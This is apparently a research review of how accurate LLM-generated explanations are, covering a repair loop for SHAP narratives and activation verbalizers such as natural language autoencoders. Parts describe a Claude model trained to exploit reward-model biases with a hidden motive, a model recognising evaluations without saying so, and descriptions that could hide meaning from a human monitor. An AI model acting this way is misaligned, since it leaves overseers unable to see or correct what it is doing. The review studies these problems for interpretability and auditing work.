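Neither work tested labels that show where a statement came from, so their lessons for narratives are tentative. They suggest labelling both kinds of statement and saying whether anyone has checked them. A developer should then test whether readers can tell which statements describe the prediction, since asking only whether they like the labels wouldn't show whether they can.

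### Repairing the reports step by step

He and Martens built their repair system from up to four components, which they call agents:

1. The narrator is the generator. In the main experiments, it started from an existing draft.
2. The evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values from the draft, and a program compares them with the input table. The feedback names the feature and the type of error, but not the correct answer.
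3. An optional critic looks up the correct answer and gives specific instructions, such as moving a sentence or reversing a direction. One version uses only fixed rules, and another adds a language model to condense the instructions.
4. An optional coherence agent reads the draft without the table and suggests changes to its wording, structure and order.
5. The narrator revises the draft, and the cycle starts again.

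The researchers combined these components into five designs and tested each with five generators on 100 cases, 20 each from datasets on students, football, credit, diabetes and stroke. All the designs started from the same 100 drafts and allowed two revisions. The simplest design, with only a narrator and an evaluator, worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first revision cut the number of narratives with apparent errors from 30 to 6, and the second cut it to 3. Running Claude cost about two euro cents per narrative.

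Claude could apparently find the correct answers in its original prompt, which still contained the table. Other generators needed more help. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left apparent errors in 14 narratives under the simplest design, but in 5 when a critic gave specific instructions. Longer narratives were harder to repair. When they covered eight features instead of four, final rank accuracy with a rule-based critic ranged from 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.97 for DeepSeek.

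Adding the coherence agent undid much of the benefit. With Claude, rank accuracy fell on four of the five datasets when the critic used fixed rules, and on three when the critic used a language model. It fell most on the football data, from 0.875 to 0.750.

One reason is that grouping similar factors can disturb their ranking. In a credit narrative, the agent suggested moving a sentence about an unfavourable factor because it separated two about favourable ones, but the move would have changed the factor's implied rank.

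The stopping rule probably also contributed. Without the coherence agent, the system stopped as soon as it found no errors. With the agent, every narrative went through both revisions, including those that were already correct. In the design with a language-model critic, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 20 after the first revision, then rose to 28 after the second. Keeping the last version that passed the check would probably have prevented some of this damage.

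Even at its best, the loop corrects only reported claims. The evaluator extracts an assumption for each feature, but the feedback covers only ranks, signs and values. The narrator's prompt also forbids changes to anything the feedback doesn't mention, so the narrator could reverse a feature's direction and still keep the reason it gave for the original one.

The coherence agent can introduce unsupported claims. According to one draft, a student's perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors". The agent proposed changing this to "The model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". The change removes the hedge and turns an assumption into a claim about the prediction model, and no part of the system would check that claim.

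### A proposed second loop for assumptions

A second loop could handle the assumptions once the reports are correct. The version proposed below combines existing methods, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Label.** A language model splits the narrative into claims and labels each one by comparing it with the generator's input.
2. **Remove.** The system deletes any reason that explains a direction the first loop has reversed, any unsupported claim about the prediction model, and any assumption that reliable evidence contradicts.
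3. **Source.** It compares the remaining assumptions with the approved list and attaches a source where one supports the claim for similar people.
4. **Mark.** It moves assumptions without a source to a separate field and labels them as unchecked. If the person may contest the decision, it deletes them instead.
5. **Recheck.** It extracts the reported claims again, since the edits may have changed a rank or direction. If errors remain after two attempts, it uses a fixed template.

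*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) shows one way to do the labelling step. It uses a language model to compare each sentence of an AI-generated peer review with the human review on which the AI review was based. The model labels a sentence "Human" if it follows entirely from the human review, "Hybrid" if only part of it does, and "AI" if none of it does. For narratives, the input table would take the place of the human review.

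Most sentences containing "because" would probably count as hybrids, so the proposed loop splits them first. Also, none of the three labels covers contradictions. For example, "Going out lowered the chance" might count as a hybrid because the table includes going out, so the labels can't replace the check on signs.

### The student narrative, corrected

Applied by hand to the constructed student narrative, the two loops could produce this text:

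> *From the prediction model's results:* The model gives this student a 43% chance of passing, compared with a baseline of 60%. The most important factor is the student's 2 past failures, followed by 12 absences. Both lowered the predicted chance. The third is study time, recorded as 3, which raised it. The fourth is going out very often (5 out of 5), which raised it slightly. All other factors together lowered it slightly. These results show how each factor affected the prediction, but not why.
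>
> *General background, not taken from the model and not yet checked:* Gaps in earlier material may make later material harder to follow. Missed lessons may be hard to make up. The model may rely on past failures and absences for other reasons.

The report now has the correct number of absences, the correct direction for the effect of going out, and all four features in the right order. It also gives the recorded study time, which the original left out. The reason about late nights is gone because it explained an effect that the table contradicts. The report doesn't offer a new reason for the positive effect of going out, since a generator could easily make one up and nobody would have checked it.

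The two remaining assumptions are now hedged and no longer follow "because", so readers are less likely to mistake them for reasons for the model's prediction. The text is less fluent than the original, and readers have to work out for themselves which assumption relates to which factor. Putting each assumption in brackets after its factor would make the connection clearer, but would also make the assumption look more like the reason for the prediction.

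If a fact-checker finds good evidence for one of the assumptions, the school can add the source and change that assumption's label. If the school uses the prediction to assign remedial classes, it can delete the second paragraph without losing any of the report.

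## When the explanation describes a model's internal activations

Anyone with the input table can check the corrected student narrative line by line. But some explanations describe a language model's activations, which nobody can read directly. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes at each layer while it processes text. A verbalizer is a language model that describes these activations in words, and the model it describes is the target model. Verbalizers are appealing because activations may contain information missing from the target's output, for example that the target has recognised a safety test.

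Reports and additions are harder to separate here than in a narrative. A row of a SHAP table names a feature and gives its direction, whereas an activation of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, is a list of 3,584 unlabelled numbers. The verbalizer also has its own background knowledge. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the example of a text about the 2002 Directors Guild of America Awards, hosted by Carl Reiner. A verbalizer might describe the text fluently but name the wrong host, a mistake that a reader who has the text can catch. But if it names the right host, the reader can't tell whether the name came from the activation or from the verbalizer's background knowledge.

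### Whose knowledge appears in the description

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers convey anything about the target model beyond the text it has read. It examines two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the prompt of a language model with no special training. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations for the whole text.

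In the first experiment, the target read a text that mentioned, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer had to name the country's currency. The experiment used six kinds of question. For comparison, the researchers gave the text and the question to the same language model without any activations. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model used as target and verbalizer | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
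|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

LIT beat the text-only baseline on some kinds of question, but not on average. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence about the target, because a verbalizer could read the country's name from the activations and supply the currency itself. To test whether this was possible, the researchers trained another model to rebuild the text from Llama's activations and had an ordinary language model answer from the rebuilt text, which also gave an average accuracy of 0.64.

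Next, they trained target models on biographies of invented people, so a verbalizer could not have learned the facts in its own training. Each person had six attributes, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the person's name. LIT named the right country for 72% of these people, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline, which could suggest that it was reading the country from the target's activations.

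A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. When the verbalizers read activations from a target trained on the shuffled attributes, their answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes more often than the ones the target had learned. A third version used wholly invented people and attributes. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the researchers had confirmed that the target could answer correctly.

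Finally, they taught the invented facts to the verbalizer. The table below averages the published accuracies over the six attributes.

| Who had learned the invented facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 0 |
| Target and verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The verbalizers did no worse when the target model had no information about these people, so they were reporting their own knowledge as if it were the target's.

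The last two rows come from a larger dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so guessing would earn some points, especially for Patchscopes, which gets several attempts at each question. The zeros may not be entirely due to the verbalizers, because the facts may have been hard for any method to read from the activations. A simple classifier trained directly on the activations averaged only 0.25 on the larger dataset.

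The experiments still provide a useful control, which is to give the two models different knowledge and check which model's knowledge appears in the description. The reversed-table experiment similarly used input that contradicted the generator's existing assumptions. Instead of invented people, Li and colleagues suggest using facts from after the verbalizer's training data ends, or questions that the two models answer differently. If adding the target's activations changes the verbalizer's answer, the verbalizer may be reading them.

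The researchers used models with about 8 billion parameters and mainly tested question answering. Verbalizers might do better if they were larger, or if they described an activation without a question to prompt a guess.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a verbalizer of this second kind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system of two language models that learn together:

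1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from them.

Nobody has to know what an activation means in order to train the system, because the original activation serves as the correct answer. The usual score is

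fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A system that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect system would score 1. The systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore warm-start both models on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and guesses which features a language model would use to predict the next words. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those guesses.

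A false description can help the reconstructor almost as much as a true one. Suppose the target processes a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the description wrongly says that the passage mentions a particular Joseon king. The reconstructor can still use the king's name to identify the passage's country and period. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

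Denamganaï (2026) proves a stronger version of this claim in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If a verbalizer always wrote "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, reconstruction would be as good as with the ordinary words, but a human reader would be wrong every time. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions.

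This example is extreme, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such private codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. The common problem is that descriptions contain false claims written in ordinary language.

### Checking single claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common false content is by splitting descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into claims and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against the text Opus had read. The text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims naming a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For instance, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage didn't mention.

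The researchers looked for signs that could help a reader decide which claims to trust, including repetition. They ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true. Repetition is helpful but not conclusive, because neighbouring activations come from almost the same text and could prompt the same wrong guess.

The effect of a claim on reconstruction was another possible sign of whether it was true, since deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one, and individual results varied so much that the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses one claim at a time instead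 of deleting it and measures how much reconstruction worsens. This test has a similar weakness, because reconstruction can depend on the wording of a claim whose content is false.

### Starting from false descriptions

If training rewarded truth, it should correct a system that starts out writing falsehoods. An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B tested this (cited by Denamganaï and by Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*). One system had the usual warm start. For the other, the experimenters told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged each system's claims about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for partly correct ones.

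| Warm start | Final variance explained | Accurate claims before reconstruction training | Accurate claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many accurate claims as the other. Training barely helped the system with the false start and made the ordinary system less accurate.

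Training did remove other kinds of bad text. In a separate run, Claude ended every description with the remark that Carthage must be destroyed, and the remark disappeared within 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false statement that changes with the text can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

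A few accurate words may also account for most of a system's performance. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the end of the snippet correctly. A system whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last token, still reached 0.67.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's training setup for that model, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems. Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims, but its variance explained was only 0.61. This comparison also mixes different models, texts and judges, but it gives no reason to use reconstruction as a measure of accuracy.

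### Replications and partial remedies

Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's training procedure on three open models and tested four systems Anthropic had released. They scored usefulness and truth separately. To score usefulness, they had a language model that saw only the description answer questions about the original text or try to pick its true continuation from ten candidates. To score truth, they had a separate judge compare each claim in the description with the text.

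With the released systems, the reader picked the right continuation in 97–99% of cases and correctly answered 79–86% of questions about the text's properties, but the text did not support 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions. In one case, the text gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description contained three wrong names. The description was right that the passage was about someone's real name, which could be enough for the reader to pick the right continuation.

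The 76–93% figure counts both claims that the text contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts, so it doesn't show how many were false. A claim labeled "unsupported" could also be a correct statement about the target's processing, since the text alone would not confirm it.

In the three repeated runs, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude systems. The models and scoring methods differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but neither shows that better reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful.

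Lek and colleagues then changed the reward in a version called Flow-NLA, which adds random noise to an activation and rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor remove it. The reconstructor has to learn the whole range of activations that would fit a description, not just a single best guess. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78% under the original reward to 61%, and the descriptions were about as useful. The improvement was smaller for the other two models, and most claims still lacked support in all three.

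Rewarding accuracy directly also helps, but it can make the text vague. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer learned to give less information. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with this reward described an academic event, probably at a university. Adding the reward only for a short final phase made claims more accurate without making them much vaguer.

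The judge in this experiment could check claims only against the text and sampled continuations. Its instructions were to neither reward nor penalise claims about the model's inner state, so the method does not directly improve the accuracy of those claims.

### What the descriptions have been good for

Inaccurate descriptions can still give investigators useful leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned that language well before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was a native speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

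Anthropic also tested the method in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed biases of the models that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover this motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other tools for examining activations.

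Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study from which the altered model had learned about these biases. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of that model, so it had probably learned about the study too. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest testing this by giving the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still named the study, it would be using its own knowledge. That might not matter to the auditor, since the knowledge came from the altered model, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to know whether the altered model was drawing on the study in a particular answer.

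Other experiments tested whether descriptions capture something that affects the model's behaviour. In one, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit", and the description of an activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the rabbit in the description corresponded to something the model was using, though it doesn't confirm the description's other claims.

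Descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised some evaluations without saying so. Signs of this appeared in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. They became less common, or at least no more common, when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. A verbalizer that only detected test-like text could have produced both results. A third result is harder to explain this way, because the researchers changed the activations directly. Pushing them towards a pattern associated with being tested produced more such descriptions, and pushing them the other way produced fewer.

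Bazzani and Mossing provide evidence that descriptions can contain information the target wouldn't report if asked. They had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essayist's native language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Older verbalizers failed this text-only comparison. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger reader might not need the descriptions.

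Denamganaï tested whether descriptions let a reader tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. Each test included one true account and eight false ones. Scores ranged from 0%, when the description helped no more than one from an unrelated conversation, to 100%, when it led to a perfect ranking. When the false accounts described other conversations, readers of the Qwen2.5-7B descriptions scored 58–74%. When the false accounts changed only one or two claims, a language model scored 12% using the Qwen descriptions and about 25% using those for Gemma-3-12B. The same language model scored 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

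### What changes without an input table

The case for separate scores is at least as strong here as for narratives, because a system can rebuild activations well while most of its claims are inaccurate. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 training steps, reconstruction kept improving but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem. An evaluator should therefore report reconstruction, the accuracy of claims and usefulness for a given task separately.

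The sorting procedure for narratives needs more adjustment. Its second step compares each claim with the generator's input, but here the input is the unreadable activation. The evaluator has to use other evidence, which depends on the claim:

| Claim in a description | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| The text concerns Korean historical records | The text that the target read |
| The next line will end in "rabbit" | The target's continuation, and experiments that edit the activation |
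| The model worked out the answer before a tool replied | Other methods of tracing what influenced the answer |
| A hint in the prompt caused the answer | A second run without the hint |
| The model suspects a test | Indirect evidence only |

Even when a claim is about the text, checking it against the text differs from checking a narrative against its table, because the text shows whether the claim is true but not whether the activation contained the information. A verbalizer that guessed correctly from its background knowledge would still get a perfect score.

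Claims about the target's processing are the hardest to check, but they are also the main reason to use a verbalizer, since anyone can read the text directly. Researchers can test some of these claims experimentally. For example, Opus 4.6 once reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a deliberately faulty tool had returned 492. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this with a separate method that traces how internal features affect an answer.

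The descriptions don't always help in cases where researchers can establish the truth. Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions and ran each question again without the hint to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could tell little about its influence from them. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related study in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

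Most claims about what a model suspects or intends have no such test. A verbalizer that often invents quotations deserves less trust on these claims too, but its error rate for claims about the text can't be applied to them directly. For Opus 4.6, it would be unclear whether "the model suspects a test" should count as a theme, with 64% support, or as a detail, with 24%. The claim might also be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to how well the verbalizer describes text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore limit their accuracy figures to claims about the text, and Anthropic looks for independent evidence before fully trusting a description of a model's reasoning.
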